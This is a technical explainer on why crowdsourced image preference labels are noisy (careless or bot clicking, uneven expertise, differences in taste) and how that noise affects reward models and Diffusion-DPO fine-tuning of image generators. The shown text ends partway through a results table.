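# Why online human preference labels for images are noisy: bad faith, uneven expertise and differences in taste

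## What is an image preference label, and how does it train a model?

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train it in two broad stages. They first train it on a huge number of captioned images, which lets it draw almost anything but does not steer it towards the pictures people like best. They then fine-tune it on preferences. People compare generated pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to produce more pictures like the ones they chose.

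This later stage uses preference labels, each of which records that one person chose one of two images made for the same prompt. In this report, an annotator is anyone who gives such a label, whether a volunteer, a website user or a paid worker, and an online label is one collected over the internet. ("Online" has a different meaning in online reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own fresh outputs.) Online labels are cheap and plentiful, but many are unreliable. Following one label from the click to the change in the generator's weights helps show where the noise enters.

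### How Pick-a-Pic collected its labels

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected Pick-a-Pic, a widely used open dataset of image preferences, through a web application they publicised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user types a prompt, gets two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. Each choice becomes one row of data containing the prompt, the two images, and the winner or the tie. In pilots, this format led to more user engagement and more agreement between raters than showing either two or four images without a tie option.

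When the paper was written, the application had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and 66,798 prompts, or about 150 rankings per user. The paper's experiments use a filtered set of 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which are all old models now.

The clicks are spread very unevenly across prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the version with about 584,000 choices, 34.9% of instances use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, though such prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. The replacement rule probably explains some of this, since a user who keeps the same prompt produces a long run of labels, and the same winning image can appear in many of them. The dataset therefore contains far fewer independent opinions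 than its million rows suggest.

Researchers disagree about whether volunteers should label images. Kirstain and colleagues chose volunteers because the person who typed the prompt knows what they wanted, while a paid worker has to guess and has no stake in the result. Wu and colleagues object that users' anonymity makes it hard to control quality or look for bias. An earlier version of their dataset relied on Discord users, but for the new one they hired 50 contractors to label images and 7 to check their labels. Every labeler completed an orientation and a test in which they ranked 300 groups of images. The team hired 61% of the candidates, and the checkers reviewed at least 10% of the work.

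That is far more supervision than Pick-a-Pic had, although Kirstain and colleagues did ban users who clicked implausibly fast. Wu and colleagues still had no fixed standard of correctness. They accepted some candidates whose rankings differed from the checkers', as long as those candidates could explain their choices. Their comparison of datasets lists these annotators as experts, but none had special training in art.

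### From clicks to scores

A generator cannot learn directly from a row that records "left image won". Something has to turn choices into numbers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each image a score s and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

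If both images score the same, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the gap counts. The formula doesn't account for who is choosing.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores from preference labels. For each label, its training minimises

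loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the network's score for an image, given the prompt. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, work out what a single label does to the gap between two images. Write y = 1 if the label names A as the winner and y = 0 if it names B. One training step then changes the gap by η · (y − σ(gap)), where η is the step size.

In the pair above, where A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A widens the gap by 0.27η and a label for B narrows it by 0.73η. If A really is the better picture, a mistaken label moves the scores 2.7 times as far as a correct one. This ratio is e^gap, so it grows with the gap, and mistakes do the most damage on pairs that the reward model already ranked correctly. With many labels on the same pair, the updates cancel out on average when the predicted chance of someone choosing A equals the share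 of people who chose it.

PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, works this way with two additions. A tie counts as half a win for each image, and each example's weight is inversely proportional to how often its prompt occurs, so that long runs on single prompts don't dominate. The network is a version of CLIP, which represents texts and images as vectors in a common space. The score is the inner product of the prompt and image vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. Training took 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one full pass through the data, and finished within an hour on eight processors.

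### The reference model and beta

With a reward model in hand, a developer can let the generator produce images, score them, and shift the generator towards whatever scores well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the generator ends up exploiting its errors. The usual brake is a reference model: a frozen copy of the generator as it was before this fine-tuning. Training then maximises

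average reward − β · KL(generator ‖ reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the generator's distribution of images has moved from the frozen copy's, and the strength parameter β (beta) sets the price of moving. For a given prompt, the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an image ∝ reference probability · e^(r / β)

Suppose again that A scores 1 point more than B. With β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 2.7. With β = 10 it multiplies them by only 1.1, and with β = 0.1 by about 22,000. Lai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small β raises reward but reduces variety and stability, while a large β preserves both but raises reward only a little. The formula treats a real difference in quality and an error in the scores alike, so if mistaken labels gave A its extra point, a small β amplifies the mistake just as strongly.

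### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The formula above can be solved for the reward that would have produced a given fine-tuned generator from its frozen reference copy. This implied reward is β · log(new probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two images share one. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the generator to minimize that loss.

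For image generators there is a complication. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They learn this by taking a finished picture, adding noise to it, and predicting the noise that went in. The probability of a finished picture under such a model is very expensive to compute, since many different denoising paths could lead to it. Diffusion-DPO uses prediction errors instead. It adds noise to the winner and to the loser, runs both the generator and its frozen copy on each, and measures the four squared errors. For a noised image x_t, let

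D(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise that went in, ε_θ is the prediction of the generator in training, and ε_ref is the frozen copy's prediction. D is negative when the generator has become better than the frozen copy at denoising that picture. The loss, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, write it out, is then

loss = −log σ( −β · T · ω(λ_t) · [D(winner) − D(loser)] )

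averaged over the labelled pairs, over random noise and over random steps t. T is the number of denoising steps and ω(λ_t) is a weight that depends on the noise level. Suppose the three factors in front multiply to 500, and training has brought the winner's error 0.002 below the frozen copy's and the loser's 0.001 above it. The bracket comes to −0.003, the argument of σ is 1.5, and the generator now implies an 82% chance that the winner wins. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the frozen copy would have sufficed, and the push from this label would have faded sooner.

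Each label pulls the generator towards one picture and away from another. If the label marks the wrong picture as the winner, the generator gets better at reproducing the worse picture and worse at reproducing the better one. On the first training step, the generator and its frozen copy are identical, so every bracket is zero and σ gives 50% for every pair. A label that someone clicked without looking therefore carries the same weight at this step as one that someone thought about. The formula also lacks PickScore's correction for repeated prompts.

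### Preference labels in current generators

Much of this approach dates from 2023 but is still in use. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images from two unnamed models. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026, and the team removed careless voters before training. They then used the reward model to fine-tune two recent generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

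More votes helped, with sharply diminishing returns. An AI judge preferred the fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev to the original 53.7% of the time when the reward model was trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. These runs also used automatic checks on whether the image matched the prompt. With only the preference reward, trained on five million filtered votes, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model 50.7% of the time, which is no real improvement.

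Ban and colleagues also ran their recipe with PickScore in place of their own reward model. In its final form, the PickScore version beat the original 62.6% of the time, against 66.0% for the version trained on Arena votes. A different AI judge ranked the two the other way, with win rates over the original of 62.3% for PickScore and 57.2% for Arena. The 2023 clicks used to train PickScore are still shaping generators in 2026, and it is not obvious that the newer votes, about nine times as many, work better.

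Researchers also still train models on Pick-a-Pic. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) used the dataset's enlarged second version to train every method they compared, although they fine-tuned fast variants of SDXL, an older generator.

Some developers don't take labels from the public. For Qwen-Image, the Qwen Team (2025, *Qwen-Image Technical Report*) had human annotators pick the best and worst of several images for one prompt, then trained on those pairs with a loss closely related to Diffusion-DPO. For the model's successor, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*) dropped pairs and asked annotators to score single images from 1 to 5, reasoning that a pair records which image is better but not how good either one is. The evidence they show is a set of side-by-side sample images, so it is too early to dismiss pairs. Annotators can also be careless, untrained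 or idiosyncratic when they score single images.

### Three sources of label noise

Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the preferences the trainer wants the model to learn. It has three main sources.

One source of noise is carelessness or bad faith. A careless label comes from someone who paid no real attention, and a manipulated label comes from someone who wanted to push the result in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues show a likely mistake from Pick-a-Pic, a pair of images for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water". They judge the losing image to be obviously better, both as a picture and as a rendering of the prompt. The recorded label doesn't show whether the user slipped, got bored or did it on purpose.

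Uneven expertise is another source of noise. An honest, attentive annotator can still miss flaws that a trained viewer would catch at once, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that falls the wrong way. The annotator would probably change the label if someone pointed out the flaw.

The last source of noise is differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people two illustrations of a human girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the one on the left and seven preferred the one on the right, but the one on the right is labeled the winner in Pick-a-Pic. More care or training would not necessarily change anyone's preference.

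Whether those seven votes are noise depends on the trainer's goal. If the goal is a generator that makes whatever the majority prefers, the seven votes are wrong, and the flip rate (the share of labels that favor the wrong image) is 28% for this pair. If the goal is to learn how opinion divides, all 25 votes are correct. A reward model trained on them would settle at a gap of about 0.94, which is a 72% chance for the left image, and deleting the minority votes would introduce an error. If the goal is a generator that suits each user, the seven votes are accurate records of seven people's preferences, and the problem is that the formula leaves out who was choosing. A click from someone who never looked at the images is useless for all three goals.

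## How often do people disagree about which image is better?

Two people who look at the same pair of generated images often choose different winners. The best-known studies used paid annotators and images from models that are now old. Annotators agreed on roughly two pairs in three when the images were about equally good, and on more than nine in ten when one was much worse. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time if ties weren't allowed.

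### Agreement in ImageReward

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on about 137,000 comparisons of images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the images generated from them. A data annotation company helped recruit the annotators, who trained on written guidelines. They rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images made for each prompt. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back.

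The team measured agreement on 40 other prompts, which gave 778 pairs of images. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time. Two of the researchers running the project did so 71.2% of the time, so they still disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. A researcher agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time and with the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time. These averages have a wide spread, ±5.6 points between annotators and ±11.1 between researchers.

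In the same table, individual annotators matched the annotators' majority on only 53.9% of pairs, which is hard to explain because a majority should be at least as easy to match as one other annotator. The 73.4% figure uses the same majority, so it deserves some caution.

### Close pairs

The effect of image quality is clearest in Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), for which Wu and colleagues hired their 50 labelers. Only one annotator ranked each group of images in the training data, so we can't measure agreement there. In the test data, ten annotators judged the images for each of 400 prompts. Every prompt has images from nine generators, and 100 prompts also have a real photograph. That makes 15,300 pairs of images and 153,000 choices.

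Agreement depended heavily on which generators made the images. It was 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, 62.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against CogView2, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE. The average over all pairs was about 78%. Wu and colleagues also found that agreement was lower when their reward model gave the two generators similar scores. Even when a real photograph was paired with an image from Stable Diffusion 2.0, annotators agreed on only 65.8% of pairs.

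The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Two annotators agree 61% of the time if the two images' scores differ by 1 point, 79% if they differ by 2 points, and 91% if they differ by 3. The range in HPD v2 therefore corresponds to gaps of about 1 to 3.3 points.

Neither the formula nor the HPD v2 data can establish why people split on close pairs. One likely reason is that small differences are easy to miss. Another is that people weigh several qualities at once. If one picture follows the prompt more closely and the other is prettier, the choice depends on which quality the annotator cares about more. If one picture is worse in every respect, everyone chooses the other, whatever their priorities.

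People often know they are unsure which image is better. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people who each judged 60 pairs. The study left out pairs with severe defects, so most differences were subtle. Participants had no time limit and took 11 seconds on average, yet they reported high confidence in only 47% of their choices, medium confidence in 37% and low confidence in 16%. When confidence was low, their eyes switched between the two images more often per second, so an uncertain label can come from someone who looked carefully.

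Li, Niu and Zhao argue in *Stable Preference* that reward models shouldn't learn a large score gap from such pairs. Their method first teaches the model the right order, then widens the gap mainly where it is already large. The evidence for this second step is thin. On ImageReward's test set, extra weight on large gaps raised accuracy from 65.8% with equal weights to 66.8%, but extra weight on small gaps also raised it, to 66.2%. On HPD v2, extra weight on large gaps raised accuracy from 80.1% with equal weights to 80.7%, while extra weight on small gaps lowered it to 79.5%.

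### What "convergence" means in HPDv3

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, built HPDv3, a successor to HPD v2 with 9 to 19 annotators per pair. They report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, and take this as a sign that their annotations are more reliable. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators on pairs with the same prompt but give no formula.

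The 59.9% figure can't be the average agreement rate in the HPD v2 test set, because the rate is higher for all 45 combinations of image sources that Wu and colleagues list. It also can't be the average share of votes for the winning image, because that share is never lower than the agreement rate. If ten people split 8 to 2, for example, the winner has 80% of the votes, but only 64% of the possible pairs of annotators agree.

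Convergence might be agreement rescaled so that chance agreement counts as zero, which would turn 78% into about 56%. It might also be the share of image pairs that reached some threshold. Both interpretations are guesses, so neither convergence figure can be compared with ImageReward's 65.3%.

Better annotators may explain only part of the gap between 59.9% and 76.5%. Ma and colleagues screened annotators with an entry test, but they also used different images. HPDv3 includes selected high-quality photographs as well as pictures from models as old as Stable Diffusion 1.1, and people agree more when images differ greatly in quality, regardless of who is judging.

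Of the comparisons they collected themselves, Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a "confidence" above 95%. This confidence differs from the share of votes, since one example has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine votes for the winner. This filtering removes many doubtful labels, but also pairs on which careful people disagree.

### What a tie option changes

Someone who has no preference between two images but must pick one is effectively choosing at random, so two such people agree half the time. If they can declare a tie, they can agree every time. But a tie option also adds a new kind of disagreement, in which one person picks a winner and the other declares a tie.

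The published agreement rate depends on how researchers count ties. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), annotators compared two written answers about whether an image was AI-generated. They agreed on 68.0% of all cases, but on 98.3% of those where both named a winner, so nearly all their disagreement was about whether either answer was better. People comparing images may well disagree more about which one is better, but researchers still have to decide how to count ties.

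With ties, chance is no longer 50%. If people use three answers equally often, two random answers match a third of the time. Researchers therefore often report a chance-corrected score such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. ImageReward's 65.3% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.31 if the two answers were equally common. Kappa also depends on how often people use each answer, so kappas from different studies aren't directly comparable.

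Combining several votes into one label can also hide ties. In the dataset behind *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 trained annotators judge each pair of images. An image wins by "strong consensus" if at least eight annotators choose a winner and at least 75% of those choose that image. Six votes for A, two for B and seven ties would count as strong consensus for A, although only 40% of the annotators preferred it.

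### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report anything from about 70% to 95%, but they use very different images and rules.

*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested whether text-only language models can lay out pictures. Two people judged the same 350 pairs of these pictures and agreed on 247 (70.6%). An AI judge matched a single annotator 74.8% of the time. The same judge scored 82.4% when the disputed pairs were left out.

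*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) had people compare 160 pairs of images rendered from ideas written by language models, with three judgments per pair. All three people agreed on 73.8% of pairs and at least two agreed on 98.8%, with a kappa of 0.69. This works out to any two annotators agreeing about 82% of the time, counting ties as an answer. That is well above ImageReward's rate, but the images came from different language models' ideas, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

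For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators checked which of two images matched the details in a prompt, such as counts, colors and positions. Each of the 900 pairs contained a correct image and a more typical-looking but wrong one, so taste should have mattered little. Agreement between annotators still ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 and averaged 0.68 on weighted kappa, which treats "A" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B". Much of the disagreement is therefore probably error, or different ideas of when to call a tie.

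*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models that uses recent image generators, reports the highest agreement. Three professional annotators agreed on 95.3% of its text-to-image pairs, excluding ties, but this was after heavy filtering. AI judges first removed the easiest pairs. After people had rated the rest, their vendor flagged disagreements for human review and corrected some judgments. The team then dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle or a majority for a tie, which left only about half the pairs. If annotators had agreed only at chance on the discarded half, the overall rate would have been about 73%.

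The 95.3% figure therefore shows that one can select recent images on which professionals agree, but it doesn't measure how often people agree about recent images in general.

### Will agreement fall as generators improve?

People will probably disagree more often as image generators improve, if they keep making the same kinds of comparison. Arena, the voting website, says that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and differences in quality become subtler. If every generator draws hands correctly, for example, people have to choose based on smaller flaws or taste. Arena also points out that a tie can mean two strong answers or two weak ones.

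Multimodal RewardBench 2 provides some indirect evidence. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro matched the human majority on 79.7% of image pairs from two different generators but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to finer differences between images from one model. The result measures an AI judge, so it doesn't show that people disagreed more on same-generator pairs. The gap matters for fine-tuning because developers often compare several outputs of the generator they are training.

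None of these studies tracks agreement over several generations of models with the same annotators and rules, so the decline in agreement is an inference. Harder prompts could also offset it by making even good generators fail in obvious ways.

### From agreement to error rate

It is tempting to read 65.3% agreement as 34.7% wrong labels, but when two people disagree, at most one of them is wrong about the pair. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

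agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

For ImageReward's 65.3%, q is about 0.78, so the flip rate is 22%. For the researchers' 71.2%, q is about 0.83. At these values, a researcher and an annotator should agree 68% of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 65.3%, which is well within the spread, so the simple model fits fairly well.

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes. For each pair, 78% of people truly prefer one image and 22% the other. Two people chosen at random agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, so the formula and the result are the same as before.

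| Measurement | Agreement | Flip rate if all disagreement is error | Split of opinion if none of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2, FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 26% | 74 to 26 |
| ImageReward, two annotators | 65.3% | 22% | 78 to 22 |
| ImageReward, two researchers | 71.2% | 17% | 83 to 17 |
| HPD v2, Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE | 93.1% | 4% | 96 to 4 |

Carelessness can also produce this agreement rate. If 45% of labels were random clicks and everyone else always chose the same image, agreement would again be about 65.3%. The true mixture could be anything in between, and we can't identify it from the agreement rate alone. To separate the sources, we need more evidence, such as repeat labels from the same person on the same pair.

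If all the disagreement is error, the flip rate is at least 22%. That figure assumes every pair is equally hard. If instead everyone gets the clearest 31% of pairs right and guesses on the rest, agreement is still 65.3%, but the flip rate is 35%. It could be higher still if annotators make the same mistakes, such as all missing a sixth finger on a hand, because shared errors don't show up as disagreement.

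*Pref-GRPO* (2025) tests a fine-tuning method by reversing 10% of pairwise outcomes at random, which it describes as roughly the typical rate of human disagreement. If two annotators' labels were each flipped independently at that rate, they would disagree on 18% of pairs. That is lower than the disagreement rates of about 22% in HPD v2 and 35% in ImageReward.

The conversion also shows that a reward model can match annotators more often than they match each other. A model that always picked the better image would match a single annotator about 78% of the time, because only the annotator would make mistakes. The ImageReward model matched annotators' choices on 65.1% of test pairs, almost exactly the rate at which two annotators matched each other. Ma and colleagues later measured 67.5% for another reward model, MPS, on ImageReward's test set.

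All of these rates come from people researchers recruited, and most come from trained or paid annotators. Anonymous website users may well agree less often. But Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so a second person who disagrees with one of them may have misunderstood the request, and the original label could still be right.

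## What do careless labels do to fine-tuning?

Known-answer tests help estimate how many annotators clicked without looking, which agreement rates can't show. They mix in items that any attentive person should answer the same way. About 8% of answers to these items are wrong in some crowds, while in others researchers have thrown out more than half their data. Random clicks rarely reverse what a model learns, but they weaken it. In one experiment, flipping 20% of the labels roughly halved what two image generators gained from fine-tuning.

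### Where careless labels come from

Rewarding people for the number of labels they produce is an obvious cause of careless labels. Midjourney, which sells access to an image generator, used to give users free computing time for ranking images, but stopped because of "extensive automation / abuse". In *Halting free-gpu rewards*, the company guessed the extent of the abuse at "perhaps as much as 50%", though it's unclear whether that means half the users, rankings or free hours.

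Midjourney later brought the reward back, along with new bot detection. Its *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours* offered one hour a day to the top 2,000 raters, and warned that people who used bots or kept "mashing random buttons" might lose their accounts. Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks* still lists the reward, and explains that votes on pairs help to fine-tune new versions. For one round of this voting, Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* told users to press 1 or 2, so a careless vote takes a fraction of a second.

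Paying workers per task creates a similar temptation. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, people took about 11 seconds per pair. A worker who spends 2 seconds instead earns five and a half times as much per hour, as long as nobody notices.

People also cheat for rewards of little value. AI Horde, a volunteer network that generates images for free, gave priority in its queue to people who rated images. LAION, a group that publishes image datasets, explained this when the two began working together. The network collected about 400,000 ratings in a month in spring 2023. Its founder complained in *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* that some people were still evading the countermeasures and rating images automatically. The founder called this poisoning the dataset, but if the bots' owners only wanted priority, their ratings were careless rather than manipulated.

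These were scores for single images, and AI Horde aimed to collect at least five per image. AI Horde acknowledges in its dataset description that some ratings may be random or malicious, but says the many valid ones should outweigh them. That's reasonable when several people rate the same image, but when a pair has only one label, there are no others to outweigh a bad one.

Tiredness probably matters too, but there is little data on it. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), researchers kept most image-comparison sessions under about 10 minutes and reasoned that attention would not drift much in that time. At 11 seconds per pair, an average Pick-a-Pic user's 150 labels would take nearly half an hour, though users could spread them over several visits.

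A worker could also let an AI model choose. This would be harder to spot than random clicking, because a good model would pass most known-answer tests. The labels would then contain the model's biases instead of random mistakes. It is unclear how often this happens in image labeling.

### How common are they?

The most direct measurement on image pairs comes from *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024), which let players of a mobile strategy game earn in-game currency by labeling pairs instead of watching advertisements. For about 6,000 of the 16,000 labels, one of the two images came from a different prompt, so anyone who read the prompt and looked at both images should have known the answer. The average player got only 74% of these pairs right. Zhou removed players who did badly, and the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy.

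A random click is right half the time, so 17% wrong answers would mean 34% random clicks if nothing else caused mistakes. The real share is probably lower, because players also struggled with prompts that named obscure celebrities, historical figures or art styles, and Zhou suspects that many didn't read the prompts closely. The figure also depends heavily on 16 of the 188 players, who gave nearly half the labels. Still, players earned more currency for accurate answers, so a crowd rewarded only for volume could easily do worse.

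Paid annotators under supervision seem to do better. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which looked for harmful outputs from image generators, paid validators averaged 92% on known-answer questions about whether an image was safe and 82% on similar questions about text. Only one validator scored below 75% on text, and the researchers concluded that this person was probably working carefully but chose "unsure" more often, so a low score doesn't prove carelessness.

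Filtering can remove much more data when the crowd is open. For *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues asked crowd workers whether generated pictures of people in new clothes looked natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural. Each worker rated 50 pictures, including five with obvious answers. The team removed workers who failed the obvious ones, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. This cut the dataset by 58%, from 1,149,144 ratings to 480,412.

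The 58% of ratings that the team dropped may include careful ones, because a worker who failed lost all 50 of their ratings. The majority rule may also have removed honest people with unusual standards. But it does target random clickers, because someone who picks one of three answers at random will disagree with the majority about 67% of the time.

Other filters find far less. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of how people rate the beauty of images and videos, excluded 16 of 145 annotators for inconsistent repeat ratings, near-constant ratings or too many fast answers. Excluding them and dropping individual fast answers removed 12% of the data. But the first two tests flagged only people who did much worse than the group average. If half the group had been careless, the average would have been bad too, and few people would have stood out.

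Some careless annotators always give the same answer, which can let them pass a badly designed test. The attention checks in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used harmless images, so anyone who answered "not harmful" every time would pass. The researchers therefore also flagged people who chose that answer unusually often. Similarly, someone who always clicked the left image in a pair would pass a known-answer test if the correct answer was always on the left. A tie option can attract the same behavior. Zhou briefly tried one and dropped it because some players chose ties by default, even when one image was clearly better.

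### Pick-a-Pic's safeguards

Pick-a-Pic's users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. Kirstain and colleagues monitored activity logs and banned people who judged images unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. They also limited each user to 1,000 interactions, but raised the limit from time to time. These measures make bots and mass clicking harder. At the original limit, one account could supply only about 0.1% of the 968,965 rankings.

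These measures do much less about an ordinary person who isn't paying attention. Someone who clicks at random every five seconds looks normal in an activity log, and none of the measures checks whether the chosen picture was better. The application also gave people a reason to click carelessly, because they had to click to get the next image.

Because of the replacement rule, a careless click also affects later comparisons. If a user picks the worse image, the better one disappears and the worse one goes on to the next comparison. If a user always clicks left and the surviving image keeps its place on the screen, the first image on the left beats every new image, good or bad, until the user changes the prompt. The errors then all favor the same image instead of canceling out.

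Other projects check their labelers more. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), crowd workers had to score at least 85% on an entrance exam before they could label images. If someone answered in under a second, the system blocked them for at least 14 days. It also allowed no more than 200 tasks a day, and each task had a 10% chance of being a test with a known answer.

At that rate, an average Pick-a-Pic user with 150 labels would have seen about 15 known-answer pairs. If the pass mark were 12 out of 15, fewer than 2% of people who clicked at random every time would pass, compared with about 65% of people who clicked at random 40% of the time and answered correctly otherwise. Known-answer tests are therefore much better at catching people who always click at random than people who do so only some of the time.

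Asking annotators for reasons may help with the second group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between written answers, required annotators to explain 28% of their choices in writing and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Having to write reasons slows down random clicking, although annotators could use an AI model to write them.

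Without such tests, the share of careless labels in Pick-a-Pic is hard to estimate. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, so the labels clearly contain information. But as a very loose upper limit, roughly two thirds of them could have been random clicks, assuming PickScore was right about every attentive choice.

Contradictory results aren't a reliable sign of careless labels either, because a consistent user can produce them. If someone prefers C to B and B to A, then B wins once and loses once. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* (2024) notes that many images in Pick-a-Pic's second version win one pair and lose another, and reports more stable training after removing these "contradictory" examples.

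### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose attentive people choose image A over image B with probability p, and a share c of all labels are random clicks. Labels then name A with probability (1 − c)p + c/2. Half of the random clicks name the image that an attentive person would have chosen anyway, so the flip rate e is c/2, and

observed probability = (1 − 2e)p + e

A flip rate of 20% therefore corresponds to 40% random clicks. If p is 0.9, the observed probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any flip rate e below 50%, because flips multiply the probability's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e, which stays positive.

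Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| True preference for the better image | True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, at least that share will favor the worse image, however bad it is, so the reward gap between the two images can't exceed 1.39. The reward model then can't distinguish a terrible image from one that is merely worse than the alternative.

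If all gaps shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate with a smaller β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the gaps shrink unevenly, so no single β can correct them all, and they also become inconsistent with each other. For example, if A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A leads C by 4.40. If 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, but the first two add up to 2.10. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

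### Why the generator still suffers

The formula applies to an unlimited supply of labels, but in Pick-a-Pic a pair normally has one label, from the user who saw it. If 90% of people prefer A, that label names B 10% of the time when no labels are flipped and 26% of the time when 20% are flipped. The model can average out these mistakes only across many similar pairs.

If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, finding the better image in a close pair takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to reach the same confidence as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% flipped, 2.8 times with 20% and 6.3 times with 30%. By this measure, a million labels with 20% flipped are about as useful as 360,000 clean ones.

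Diffusion-DPO adds another difficulty because, as in reward-model training, a label changes the model more when the model gives that label a lower probability. Each label is weighted by the probability, computed from the generator being trained, that the image labeled the loser should have won.

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in a group of similar pairs where everyone would prefer the better image. At the first step, every label has a weight of 0.5, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one. Later, when the generator implies an 82% chance that the better image is preferred, each correct label has a weight of only 0.18 and each wrong one has 0.82. The correct labels then contribute 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164, so the generator drifts back towards 80%. At 80%, the wrong labels contribute as much as the correct ones, though they make up only a fifth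 of the total.

The effects of wrong and correct labels cancel only to the extent that the image pairs resemble each other. Each wrong label also trains the generator to reproduce the details of a particular bad picture, and no correct label is likely to undo exactly that. Developers can't ignore every label with a high weight, because some are correct labels that the generator hasn't learned yet.

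### The flipping experiments

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by flipping a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in the second version of Pick-a-Pic. They then used Diffusion-DPO to fine-tune two old models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and scored images for 500 prompts with the ImageReward model. In the table, "gain kept" is the improvement over the untuned model as a share of the improvement from fine-tuning without added flips.

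| Added flips | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gain kept | SDXL | Gain kept | 1 − 2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −0.15 | | 0.51 | | |
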